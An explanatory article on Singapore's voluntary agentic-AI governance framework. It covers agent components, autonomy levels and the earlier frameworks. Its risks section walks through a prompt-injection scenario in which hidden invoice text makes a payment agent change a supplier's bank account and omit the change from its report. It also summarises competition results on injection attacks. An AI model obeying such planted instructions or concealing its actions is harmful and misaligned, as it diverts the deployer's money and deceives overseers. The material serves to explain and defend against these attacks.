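# Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI

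## The January 2026 framework and the systems it covers

The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is voluntary guidance from the Singapore government for organisations that use AI agents. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to plan and take actions over several steps towards a goal set by a user. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, whereas an agent can look up the order, check it against the policy and send the money. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the state agency overseeing digital and media industries, wrote the framework. Josephine Teo, the Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched it on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland.

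IMDA addresses the agentic framework to deployers, the organisations that put agents to use. In its launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Teo's ministry, MDDI, included both organisations that build agents in-house and those that use third-party products. The framework therefore covers a bank that subscribes to a vendor's customer-service agent as well as a software firm that writes its own. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, thought the risks most relevant to organisations with access to sensitive data, such as financial institutions, healthcare providers and their back-end suppliers. Compliance is voluntary. When the member of parliament Sylvia Lim asked in May 2026 what would turn the "voluntary code" into enforceable standards, MDDI (2026) replied that the framework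 "sets out guidance for organisations".

Teo told reporters on launch day that the government wanted to state its expectations while organisations were still designing their agent systems, and conceded that the framework was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like it to be", according to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026). IMDA calls the framework a living document and asked companies for corrections and case studies. The January text is version 1.0, and IMDA published a revision, version 1.5, on 20 May 2026. The launch statement also promised guidelines for testing agents, which IMDA released as a starter kit on 14 October, as Chee (2026) reported in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*.

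### The parts of an agent

In version 1.0 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA acknowledges that there is no settled definition of an AI agent. It relies on features that most agents share, which are that they do some planning independently and take some actions, over multiple steps, towards a goal the user has chosen. Software agents that follow fixed rules or run on other kinds of neural network existed long before language models, and the framework does not cover them.

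The January 2026 framework divides an agent into six parts. The model, instructions and memory are also found in ordinary applications built on a language model, and planning, tools and protocols let the system act. To see how the parts fit together, suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

Her message goes to the language model at the centre of the system, which interprets the request and works out what to do. The model also receives instructions, written in advance by the shop, that describe the agent's job and its limits: handle complaints about orders, refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and pass anything involving an injury to a member of staff. Memory supplies information missing from the message, which may include an earlier conversation in which the customer sent a photograph of the crack, or the current returns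 policy from the shop's records. With only these three parts, the system would be a well-informed chatbot that could tell the customer she qualifies for a refund, but an employee would still have to pay it.

Planning lets the model act as well as answer. Developers usually train the model to reason so that it can produce a series of steps: find the order, confirm the delivery date, compare it with the policy, issue the refund, write to the customer. To carry out a step, the model needs a tool, which is a function it can call to act on another system. IMDA's examples include writing to files and databases, controlling devices and performing transactions. In a typical design, the model produces a short structured request that names the tool and the inputs, here the order number and the amount. The surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model as new text, so the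 model never accesses the payment system directly. The model then uses the result to choose its next call. If the order system returns two kettles under one order number, the plan has to change, and the model may look up the photograph again or ask the customer which one broke.

The last of the six parts, protocols, concerns how these connections work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data sources. A tool's operator offers it through an MCP server, and any agent that follows the standard can use it, so the shop's engineers don't have to write a separate connector for every system. Google's Agent2Agent Protocol is a similar standard for connecting agents to each other. The shop's agent might use it to report the damage to the courier company's agent.

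In May, IMDA added controls and logging and monitoring to its list of an agent's components in version 1.5, the revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Controls include limits on what the agent may see or change, guardrails that check its behaviour before, during or after an action, and requirements for human approval. Logging and monitoring record what the agent did so that someone can trace an error or assign responsibility for it. The January text already recommended limited permissions, human approvals and monitoring, but only as measures for deployers to take. IMDA now treats a refund agent without a payment limit or a log as missing a component that such systems usually have.

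### Action-space and autonomy

Two agents with the same six parts can differ greatly in what they can do. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of actions the agent is able and permitted to take, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself how to act towards its goal.

An agent's action-space depends on which systems its tools can reach and whether it can only read from those systems or also write to them. Some tools work only in a sandbox, a closed environment from which they cannot affect any other system, while others reach the organisation's internal databases or outside services. A refund agent that can read orders but not issue payments has a small action-space, however well it plans. In May, IMDA added tool permissions to the definition, which distinguishes between agents that have the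 same tools but different limits. For example, two agents may have the same payment tool, one with a ceiling of $50 and the other $5,000.

Computer-use agents are harder to limit this way. They operate a computer or browser as a person would, by reading the screen, clicking and typing, so they do not depend on prewritten functions. IMDA observed in January that this significantly increases what an agent can access and do. Deployers therefore gain little by withholding individual tools, because a single tool gives the agent access to whatever its user account can reach.

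An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. A shop can give its agent a detailed standard operating procedure, with checks in a fixed order, or tell it to use its own judgement to resolve complaints. IMDA added in May that most systems in companies are hybrids that combine fixed rules with some autonomy.

IMDA took the distinction from *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper that the World Economic Forum published with the consultancy Capgemini two months before the launch. The white paper describes agents along seven dimensions, including "authority", which corresponds to Singapore's action-space. In a summary for the Forum, *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen (2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which has medium autonomy because it chooses its own route across the floor, but low authority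 because it can do little besides clean. A personal digital assistant needs far more scrutiny because it may read private data on several platforms and act in its owner's name. Larsen's main point is that autonomy and authority are design choices, not fixed properties of the technology.

IMDA also drew on *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which gives a clearer example. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may process large volumes of sums in the background all day without supervision. It has a great deal of autonomy but almost no power to affect anything. An agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user before acting has more power and less autonomy. The essay also distinguishes autonomy from skill. Developers can require a highly capable agent to consult someone before every action, or let a weak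 one work alone on a simple, well-defined task. A deployer that buys a more capable model therefore does not have to give it more autonomy.

The May revision illustrates the two scales with a diagram of one software-engineering agent in four configurations:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| **Less autonomy** | Sees the list of files but needs approval to read any particular one; cannot write to files or use the web | Browses the web and reads and changes files, but only with approval at each step, under a fixed procedure, or both |
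| **More autonomy** | Searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault; cannot change files or reach external systems | Browses the web, writes code, runs tests and deploys features and fixes on its own |

IMDA does not rank the two mixed configurations, and they fail in different ways. The agent that diagnoses faults freely but cannot write to files may reach a wrong conclusion, but the program does not change until someone acts on its advice. The agent that may change files with approval is more useful because it can finish the repair, but its safety depends on the fixed procedure or on a person who reads each request properly, even after reading dozens of others.

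### Four levels of human involvement

Because autonomy depends partly on people, IMDA describes four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent, all of which were in the January text. The refund examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Level | When a person acts | A refund at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Directs and approves every step | A clerk approves the order search, the policy check and the payment one by one |
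| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent investigates alone, and a clerk approves each payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying above a set amount | The agent pays small refunds itself and asks a clerk about large ones |
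| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing during the task; may audit it afterwards | The agent pays every refund its permissions allow, and an auditor later reviews a sample |

The middle two levels both rely on approvals but have different thresholds for requiring them. Moving from the second to the third can save a shop most of its clerks' time, but it also means that no person sees a small refund before it is paid.

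These levels are a shortened version of the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which has five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. IMDA left out the consultant, whose agent plans and executes over long periods and regularly asks for preferences and direction. The consultant may be unable to take over the work or edit it directly. Many research and writing tasks suit this kind of agent, but it does not exactly match any of IMDA's four levels. The scales also differ at the highest level. In the original, the observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. IMDA's fourth level requires only that the agent need no approval while it works, so it could still include an agent that staff can pause or redirect.

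The essay identifies a problem with the approver's role that also applies to Singapore's third level. An agent told to seek approval before consequential actions may struggle to determine reliably which actions are consequential. A spending limit avoids much of this problem because the payment software can check the amount without relying on the model's judgement. An instruction to ask a colleague about unusual cases is a much weaker safeguard, since the model must first recognise that a case is unusual. The essay also proposes that outside bodies certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run, and recertify the agent whenever its tools or surroundings change. IMDA borrowed the levels but lets the deployer choose among them.

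### Several agents together

Deployers often divide a task among several agents, so that each can specialise or so that they can work in parallel. The January text describes three common arrangements:

- In a sequential arrangement, agents work one after another, and each agent's output becomes the next one's input.
- In a supervisor arrangement, one agent coordinates specialised agents under it.
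- In a swarm, agents work at the same time and hand tasks to one another when needed.

In May, IMDA added that no arrangement is right for every task. A well-defined procedure such as a refund suits a sequence, whereas brainstorming or following several lines of inquiry at once may benefit from a swarm. The revision also gives a safety reason for dividing the work: the deployer can set each agent's tools and permissions separately. In the shop, the agent that reads customers' messages would then have no access to payments, and the agent that makes payments would never read text from strangers. However, dividing the work creates more interactions between agents, which are harder to predict.

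### Four dimensions and the limits of oversight

IMDA groups its recommendations to deployers into four dimensions, which the May revision kept:

1. **Assess and bound the risks upfront:** choose tasks that suit an agent, and limit its tools, data and autonomy before it starts work.
2. **Make humans meaningfully accountable:** allocate responsibility inside and outside the organisation, and decide where a person must approve.
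3. **Implement technical controls and processes:** build safeguards into the agent, test it before release, and monitor it afterwards.
4. **Enable end-user responsibility:** tell users what the agent can do and what data it can access, and train employees who work with it.

In the January version, the four dimensions followed the stages of a project, from choosing a task to daily use. In May, IMDA added that deployers should treat the dimensions as a cycle. If monitoring finds an anomaly, they should return to the first dimension, reassess the risks and tighten the limits if necessary.

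On the second dimension, IMDA states in both versions that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". If the shop's agent handles several thousand complaints a day and each takes six steps, requiring staff to approve every step would create more work than the agent saves. People who approve a long run of correct requests also tend to stop checking them. IMDA therefore recommends checkpoints, where a person must approve before the agent goes on, and suggests placing them at high-stakes or irreversible actions and at unusual behaviour. Automated monitoring is to cover much of what happens in between.

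How far this frees an agent to work alone depends on what counts as irreversible, and the guidance supports both a strict and a looser reading. The January text lists making payments and sending communications as examples of irreversible actions. Read strictly, that would require a person to review every refund and every email to a customer. In its answer to Lim, MDDI wrote that organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions to take place without human review". Yet the third level of human involvement describes an agent that seeks approval only for payments above a predefined amount, and so makes smaller ones without review. A deployer can reconcile the two by treating mistakes on small payments as losses it can afford, but IMDA names no amount, so the deployer has to set its own.

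## Singapore's earlier AI frameworks and the May 2026 revision

The agentic framework is part of a series of voluntary guidelines that began in 2019. IMDA says the framework extends the practices it recommended to organisations in 2020, and that the earlier principles of transparency, accountability and fairness still apply to agents. Much of what a deployer should do is therefore set out in the older documents.

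### The 2019 and 2020 editions

The first framework in the series was the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, written by the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), Singapore's privacy regulator. By law, IMDA acts as the commission. The government released the framework in January 2019 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where Teo launched the agentic framework seven years later. PDPC wrote it mainly for companies that used predictive models, which learn from past data to score a loan application, forecast demand or recommend a product.

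PDPC gave advice in four areas:

- On internal governance, it told companies to make particular people responsible for each stage of the AI's use, with the support of senior management and the board.
- On decision-making, it offered a method for choosing how far a person should be involved.
- On operations, it asked companies to know where their training data came from, check it for bias, document how they chose a model and retune the model as conditions changed.
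- On customer relations, it asked them to disclose that they used AI and to decide what explanations to offer.

For the second area, a company rated the probability and severity of harm from a decision as low or high, which placed the decision in one of four cells on a grid. The company then chose among three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, and nothing happens until a person acts on the recommendation, as when a doctor considers a list of possible diagnoses. With a human out of the loop, the AI decides and nobody can override it. With a human over the loop, a person can adjust the system while it runs, as a driver does when changing a navigation system's planned route.

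PDPC's worked example was an online shop that wanted to automate its food recommendations. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so PDPC rated the severity as low and left the human out of the loop. It also advised the shop to revisit that choice, and to adjust the program if it kept promoting sugary drinks to certain customers while concern about diabetes was growing.

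The example is an easy case. The grid is less helpful for harder ones because PDPC did not specify which arrangement belongs in each cell. PDPC also published a chart that combines severity and probability into one scale, with the human out of the loop at the low end and in the loop at the high end. A company whose system might cause a rare but serious injury, or frequent trivial losses, must decide for itself where the system falls on that scale.

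A year later, the second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), kept the four areas and the grid but redefined the human over the loop as a supervisor who can take control when the model fails. It also named three further factors that companies could weigh: whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether it is reversible, and whether a person can feasibly take part. The ride-hailing company Grab provided an example of the last factor. Its system matched drivers with passengers more than 5,000 times a minute, too fast for anyone to check, and a poor match seldom endangered anybody, so Grab left people out of the loop and reviewed the model's overall performance. IMDA's view that continuous oversight of agents is impractical at scale follows the same reasoning, although an agent that can make payments can do more damage than a poor match between a driver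 and a passenger.

### The 2024 framework

PDPC had assumed that a company could usually examine its model's training data, or ask the supplier about it. This became harder once companies began building products on large language models that a few developers had trained on text from across the web. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) therefore addresses the whole supply chain, along with policymakers, researchers and the public. The foundation is a non-profit that IMDA set up to promote the testing of AI. It proposed nine dimensions:

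| Dimension | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide responsibility among model developers, application deployers and cloud providers |
| Data | Use trusted sources, and clarify the rules on personal data and copyright material in training |
| Trusted development and deployment | Follow best practice and disclose safety measures in a form like a food label |
| Incident reporting | Set up ways to report failures and fix them promptly |
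| Testing and assurance | Have third parties test systems against common standards |
| Security | Adapt information security to attacks on the models themselves |
| Content provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks |
| Safety and alignment research | Invest in making models follow human intentions and values |
| AI for public good | Widen access, train workers and reduce the environmental cost |

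The third dimension incorporates and expands the 2020 framework. Several of the other dimensions need action by governments or model developers, and a shop that only uses a chatbot can do little about them.

The foundation took its approach to accountability from cloud computing, where the provider secures the underlying infrastructure and the customer secures the application. It wanted to divide responsibility for AI in a similar way, according to how much control each party has. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines has more control than one that uses the model through a developer's service, so it has more duties, such as getting the model from a reputable platform to reduce the risk of tampering. For harms this division doesn't cover, the foundation suggested indemnities and insurance, possibly including no-fault insurance, which pays regardless of who caused the loss.

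### One refund program under three frameworks

The online shop from the previous section can show how the three frameworks fit together. Suppose its customer-service program starts as a predictive model that reads complaints and recommends whether to grant a refund, and a clerk makes the decision. Under the 2020 framework, the shop would first estimate the harm from a mistake. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund loses the price of a kettle and can complain, so the severity is low, and the shop could arguably let the program decide alone. If the shop keeps the clerk in the loop, PDPC would want the program to show her which factors led to the recommendation. The shop would also check its training data, because a model trained on the decisions of clerks who distrusted certain customers would reproduce that bias. Finally, it would tell customers that it uses AI and let them ask a person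 to review any decision that the program made alone and that mattered to them.

The shop then adds a language model that writes replies to customers. Its replies may describe a returns policy that doesn't exist or reveal one customer's address to another. Under the 2024 framework, the shop would agree with the developer on who is responsible for which failures, read the developer's safety disclosures, consider an outside test, and set up a way to report and correct bad replies. A clerk still pays out any money, so the shop loses no money on a mistaken promise until someone honours it.

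The agentic framework covers the third stage, in which the shop gives the program a payment tool, making it an agent. All the earlier duties remain, but a mistake can now move money before anyone notices. A fraudster can also try prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a complaint in the hope that the agent follows them.

### What is new for agents

IMDA kept the general method of the earlier frameworks. It still assesses risk by likelihood and impact, the two axes of the 2020 grid, but now lists agent-specific factors under each. It replaced the three arrangements for human involvement with four levels, and it divides responsibility among suppliers following the 2024 approach. The January text went further on identity, tools and testing, and gave greater weight to reversibility.

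Identity is a new problem because earlier AI systems did not log in to anything. If the refund agent works through a clerk's account, the payment records will show that she approved refunds she never saw. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity, linked to a person, department or supervising agent that is accountable for it. The records should also show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. As a rule of thumb, users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, so a clerk who may refund up to $200 could not authorise her agent to refund $500. IMDA concedes that current identity systems handle some of this badly. They usually fix permissions in advance and tie each account to one individual, but an agent may serve several people with different permissions or create other agents to help it.

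IMDA recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. For example, a refund agent needs to read an order and return money to the card used to pay for it, but it doesn't need to see the customer's other purchases or send money to a new account. The earlier frameworks had no equivalent because the models they addressed produced scores or text and did not operate tools.

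IMDA also extended testing from the final output to the whole workflow. PDPC had already recommended checking that a model gives consistent results and handles faulty input, and the AI Verify Foundation had added independent tests. An agent can pass such tests and still work unsafely, for example if it refunds the correct amount but skips the delivery-date check. IMDA therefore advises deployers to check whether the agent called the right tools, with the right inputs and in the right order, and whether it asked for approval when required.

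PDPC already considered reversibility in 2020, but in a footnote to the grid, and its concern was harm to a person, such as a refused loan that the applicant might get reconsidered. IMDA made reversibility one of the main factors in assessing an agent, and asks whether the deployer can undo what the agent does to data and systems. Some changes are hard to undo because they create obligations to others, such as when an agent enters into a contract. Automation changes which of the shop's mistakes are hard to correct. The shop can correct a wrongly refused refund by paying it later, but to reverse a wrong payment it has to get the money back from a customer.

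### Two Singapore documents from 2025

IMDA took part of its technical advice from two other government agencies. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA, 2025) released a draft addendum on agents to its guidelines for securing AI systems on 22 October 2025, and took comments until the end of December. GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, wrote the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. IMDA used both documents, along with an article by Anthropic, for its diagram of an agent's components. It also refers deployers to the two agencies' documents for a fuller list of controls. IMDA's own sample controls include requiring strict input formats for tools and letting agents connect only to approved MCP servers.

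IMDA also took from CSA the point that agents inherit the familiar weaknesses of ordinary software and language models. To find those weaknesses, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which the addendum explains. The deployer maps every workflow in the system, marks where untrusted data enters, and follows where that data can go. In the shop, the customer's complaint is untrusted. It passes to the model, which may store part of it in memory and may use it to fill in a payment request. The map would show the shop that the complaint can influence a payment, and where it could place a check. It would also show that text saved from one complaint might affect how the agent handles a later one.

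The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reported that CSA announced the final version of the addendum on 17 June 2026 and that its measures are voluntary. IMDA had published its revision four weeks earlier, so version 1.5 cites and links to the consultation draft rather than the final text.

### What changed in May

Version 1.5 incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies. Its acknowledgements include the banks DBS and OCBC, which deploy agents, but also Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, which sell them. IMDA listed these main changes:

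| Part of the framework | Added in May 2026 | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Controls, logging and monitoring as components of an agent; newer protocols, especially for agents that buy and sell; risks from interacting agents | None |
| All four dimensions | An example of applying them together | IMDA on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant |
| Assess and bound the risks | New risk factors, including the system's complexity and the use of third-party agents | Dayos, OCBC; MSD from 5 June |
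| Make humans accountable | Separate roles for platform providers and for those who build agent systems; more safeguards against automation bias | PwC, Tencent, X0PA |
| Technical controls and processes | An overview of types of control and how to choose between them; change management | City Developments with Knovel, Cyber Sierra, Google with the Singapore government, GovTech, Stability Solutions, Terminal 3 |
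| End-user responsibility | More detail on how staff lose skills and what happens when an agent is unavailable | Ant International, Workday |

The new factor on third-party agents concerns how much a deployer can see and control. A shop that buys its refund agent from a vendor may not know how the vendor stores customers' messages or when it changes the agent. IMDA also now distinguishes the company that supplies the platform from the one that builds an agent system on it, so that the shop can tell which one to ask.

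Change management is the largest addition to the third dimension. IMDA advises deployers to decide in advance which events will trigger a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, a drop in performance or a change in the law. Minor changes can have a light review, while a model update may need a full one. IMDA gives refining a prompt as an example of a minor change, but it also warns that small modifications can have large effects in a complex system. If a shop's refund limit exists only as a sentence in its agent's instructions, rewording the instructions could remove the limit. A deployer in that position should review prompt changes as carefully as model changes.

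IMDA now suggests measuring how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond, as one way to guard against automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a system that has worked well before. A low rejection rate may mean that staff are approving everything without reading it, or that the agent is usually right. To tell which, the shop would also need to recheck a sample of approved refunds.

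The May text links end users' loss of skills to business continuity. If agents take over the entry-level tasks that new staff normally learn from, there may be nobody who knows how to process a refund by hand, for example, when the agent fails. IMDA advises organisations to identify each job's core skills and give people enough training and practice to keep them.

IMDA updated version 1.5 on 5 June, adding a case study from the pharmaceutical company MSD to the 13 from outside contributors in the original May file's list of changes. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency and reviews those at higher levels more strictly. By default, it confines agents in software it buys to that software's own environment. Any other changes in June were probably small, since MSD's contribution is two pages long and every later section of the framework starts two pages later than before.

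### How IMDA gathered the case studies

IMDA invited organisations to submit their experiences through an online form, and repeated the invitation in version 1.5. It asked for deployments that demonstrate at least one of the four dimensions, to serve as "practical examples of responsible deployment", and promised to acknowledge contributors. PDPC had used company examples similarly in 2020, when it added illustrations from Grab, Mastercard and others to the second edition and published a separate compendium.

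This method is a good way to collect workable ideas, but it provides little evidence of how often they work. A company whose agent had paid the wrong people or leaked customer records would have little reason to report it, and the invitation did not include a request for such reports. The contributors also chose which results to report. Dayos, for example, gives the annual saving from its helpdesk agent but not the agent's error rate.

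The contributors describe some problems, mostly ones they found during development or testing. Cyber Sierra, which builds agents for compliance work, says its system gave inaccurate answers when it relied on expired documents, and that it restructured the source material to prevent this. Google and the Singapore government report mistakes that agents made during their trial. None of the 14 contributors describes an agent that harmed a customer or caused a serious loss in live use.

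## The risks the framework identifies

IMDA sets out the risks of agents before it recommends safeguards. Most of the weaknesses are familiar from older software and language models, but their effects can differ because agents can take actions. For example, an agent that gets a date wrong may book an appointment for the wrong day instead of only misinforming one person, as a chatbot would.

### Five kinds of harm

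IMDA named five kinds of harm in January and kept all five in May. The examples from the online shop are illustrations.

| Harm | IMDA's examples | In the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | Booking an appointment on the wrong date; writing flawed code | The agent refunds the wrong order |
| Unauthorised actions | Going ahead without the human approval that company policy requires | The agent pays a $900 refund without asking a clerk |
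| Biased or unfair actions | Favouring certain vendors, grant applicants or job candidates | The agent demands more proof of damage from customers with foreign names |
| Data breaches | Exposing customer details, trade secrets or internal messages | The agent sends one customer's address to another |
| Disruption to connected systems | Deleting the code of a live service; flooding an outside system with requests | The agent queries the courier's system so often that it stops responding |

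How much harm an error causes depends on the action. Booking a haircut for the wrong date is inconvenient, but IMDA points out that getting a medical appointment wrong may affect a patient's health, and that attackers can exploit flawed code.

IMDA's executive summary mentions making payments as an ability that can help or hurt, but the list of harms does not include payments. A bad payment can fall into either of two categories. It is erroneous if the agent was allowed to pay but got the amount or the recipient wrong, and unauthorised if the agent had no permission to make it. The difference matters when a deployer chooses safeguards, because a $500 ceiling in the payment software stops an unauthorised payment of $900 but not a $400 payment to the wrong person.

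An unauthorised action may also create a legal problem. In *Supporting the Safe Adoption of Agentic AI*, the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia described it as an open question how far an agent can bind the company that uses it. If an agent orders goods without permission, the company and the seller may both reasonably think they are in the right.

IMDA clarified two of the harms in May. Acting without authority now includes ignoring a user's explicit instruction to ask before acting, even where no company policy requires approval. The January definition of data breaches already covered manipulating data as well as exposing it. The revision explains that agents generally have more access to data than chatbots, and can wrongly change records as well as leak them.

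### Where the harms begin

IMDA traces these harms to the parts that distinguish an agent from a chatbot, which are planning, tools and protocols.

In January, IMDA warned only that an agent might hallucinate (produce something false but plausible) and make a wrong plan. The May text adds two other ways for a plan to fail. An agent may misread what the user meant, for example by deleting old invoices when an accountant asks it to "clear" them, meaning pay them. It may also drift from a sound plan, as when a refund agent stops checking delivery dates halfway through a long exchange with an angry customer.

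In January, IMDA listed three risks in how agents use tools: calling tools that do not exist, calling tools with the wrong input, and using tools in a biased way. In May, it added calling the wrong tool. Calling a tool that does not exist is usually the least harmful because the surrounding software has nothing to run and returns an error, but a call to a real payment tool with the wrong account number goes through. Tools also connect the agent to outside systems, so an attacker can reach the agent through the text it reads.

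The protocols that connect agents to tools also expose agents to attack. IMDA's example is an untrusted MCP server containing code that steals the user's data. Suppose a company connects its agent to a free currency converter that a stranger offers through such a server. The agent sends the amount and the supplier's name and receives a correct exchange rate, but the server also copies everything it receives to its owner. The agent planned well and called the right tool with the right input, so a better model or better instructions would not have prevented the leak.

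### A payment agent and two ways to lose money

A hypothetical agent that pays a company's suppliers shows how a mistake differs from an attack. The agent can read four databases, which hold supplier records, purchase orders, delivery records and contracts. It can also edit supplier records, send emails and make payments. When an invoice comes in, it finds the supplier, matches the invoice to a purchase order, confirms that the goods arrived, pays, and reports to the finance team.

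Harbour Packaging sends an invoice for $8,400, but the agent mistakenly selects the database record of a different supplier, Harbour Packing. It then uses the order number on the invoice to find the correct purchase order and delivery, and pays the $8,400 to Harbour Packing. Because the agent used a real tool to pay a real supplier the right amount, the log records a successful payment. The company learns of the error when Harbour Packaging asks for its money, and has to recover the payment from Harbour Packing. The payment software could have prevented this by refusing any payment whose supplier number differs from the one on the purchase order.

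A month later a fraudster emails the company an invoice under Harbour Packaging's name. In white text on the white page, the fraudster writes that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number, and instructs the agent to update the record and leave the change out of its report. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because the model receives the company's instructions, the database results and the invoice as one continuous text, and it may treat a sentence from the invoice as a command.

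If the attack works, the agent replaces the account number. It then finds no purchase order for the invoice, rejects it and reports the rejection, so it appears to have worked correctly. The company has not yet lost anything. Ten days later, the real Harbour Packaging bills the company for goods it has delivered. The agent matches the bill to the order, confirms the delivery and pays the account on record, which now belongs to the fraudster. The check on supplier numbers does not catch the fraud because the supplier number is correct.

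The company could also reduce the risk by removing the agent's ability to edit supplier records, which the agent does not need to pay invoices, or by requiring an employee to telephone the supplier before any new bank details take effect. The agent's access to contracts is a separate weakness, since the sender could also use planted text to get the agent to email them a competitor's prices.

### How often prompt injection works

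Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured the success of such attacks through a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The organisers built 41 scenarios: 18 with agents using tools for work such as finance or online retail, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with computer-use agents.

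In each scenario an agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the contestant could write text in one place that an outsider might control, such as an email, a comment in code or a web page. The text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the user's summary of urgent mail.

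The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout, with no sign that the contestants were running out of attacks that worked.

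Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type, so the rates do not show how often agents fall for attacks in ordinary use. The contestants could see the whole conversation, knew which action they had to trigger and could try repeatedly, whereas a real fraudster usually has to guess what tools a company's agent has. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt over several messages.

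Some newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 includes results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against that model, compared with 9.2% against the most resistant model from another developer and between 24% and 53% against most of the others.

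The same report also shows how much an attack's success depends on the attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. The attacker succeeded in 9.3% of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added a filter that checks what the agent reads for planted instructions, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. It had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, an advantage few real attackers would have.

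Security expert Bruce Schneier discussed similar results for an earlier Claude model in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He calls prevention "impossible in the general case" but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. Low success rates are also less reassuring when attacks cost almost nothing to send. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. A company whose agent reads strangers' invoices should therefore expect a planted instruction to work eventually, and limit what the agent could do when that happens.

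### How errors compound

A small mistake by an agent can also cause a lot of damage, even without an attacker. In IMDA's supply-chain example, a hallucinated inventory figure leads to orders for far too much or too little stock. In January, IMDA described this as an error that one agent passes to others. In May, it broadened the description to any mistake that spreads from one step to later ones, including within a single agent.

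Long tasks make such a mistake more likely. Suppose a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, nearly one in five 20-step runs would contain at least one error. With 100 steps, the chance of a faultless run falls to about 37%. To complete 20 steps without error 99% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each step.

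Real steps are rarely independent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute that IMDA cites in the May text, gives several reasons. For example, an agent may forget earlier instructions as its working text grows during a task. Later steps would then succeed less often than early ones, and the true success rate for the whole task could be below 82%.

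Errors can also share a cause. If an ambiguous instruction makes an agent fail at ten steps in the same run, the failures spoil one run instead of ten. For the same average error rate per step, more runs would then be faultless than calculated, but the flawed runs would contain more errors on average.

Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how much damage a single run can do. A manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent then pays extra for urgent deliveries of materials, a planning agent moves workers from other products and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses in three states. These three agents do their work correctly but don't check the forecast. A human colleague might have asked why demand had suddenly risen tenfold.

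Assuming that agents fail independently is most harmful when a company relies on them to check each other. If two agents each miss 1% of frauds independently, both will miss only one fraud in 10,000. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spot, both may miss one in 100, and the second agent adds nothing. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents built on one model that all overlook a new scheme, so their agreement increases the system's confidence in a wrong answer. Agents that can see each other's answers may also conform to the majority. A company could reduce these problems by using a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule that flags any forecast more than double the previous quarter's.

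### Risks from several agents

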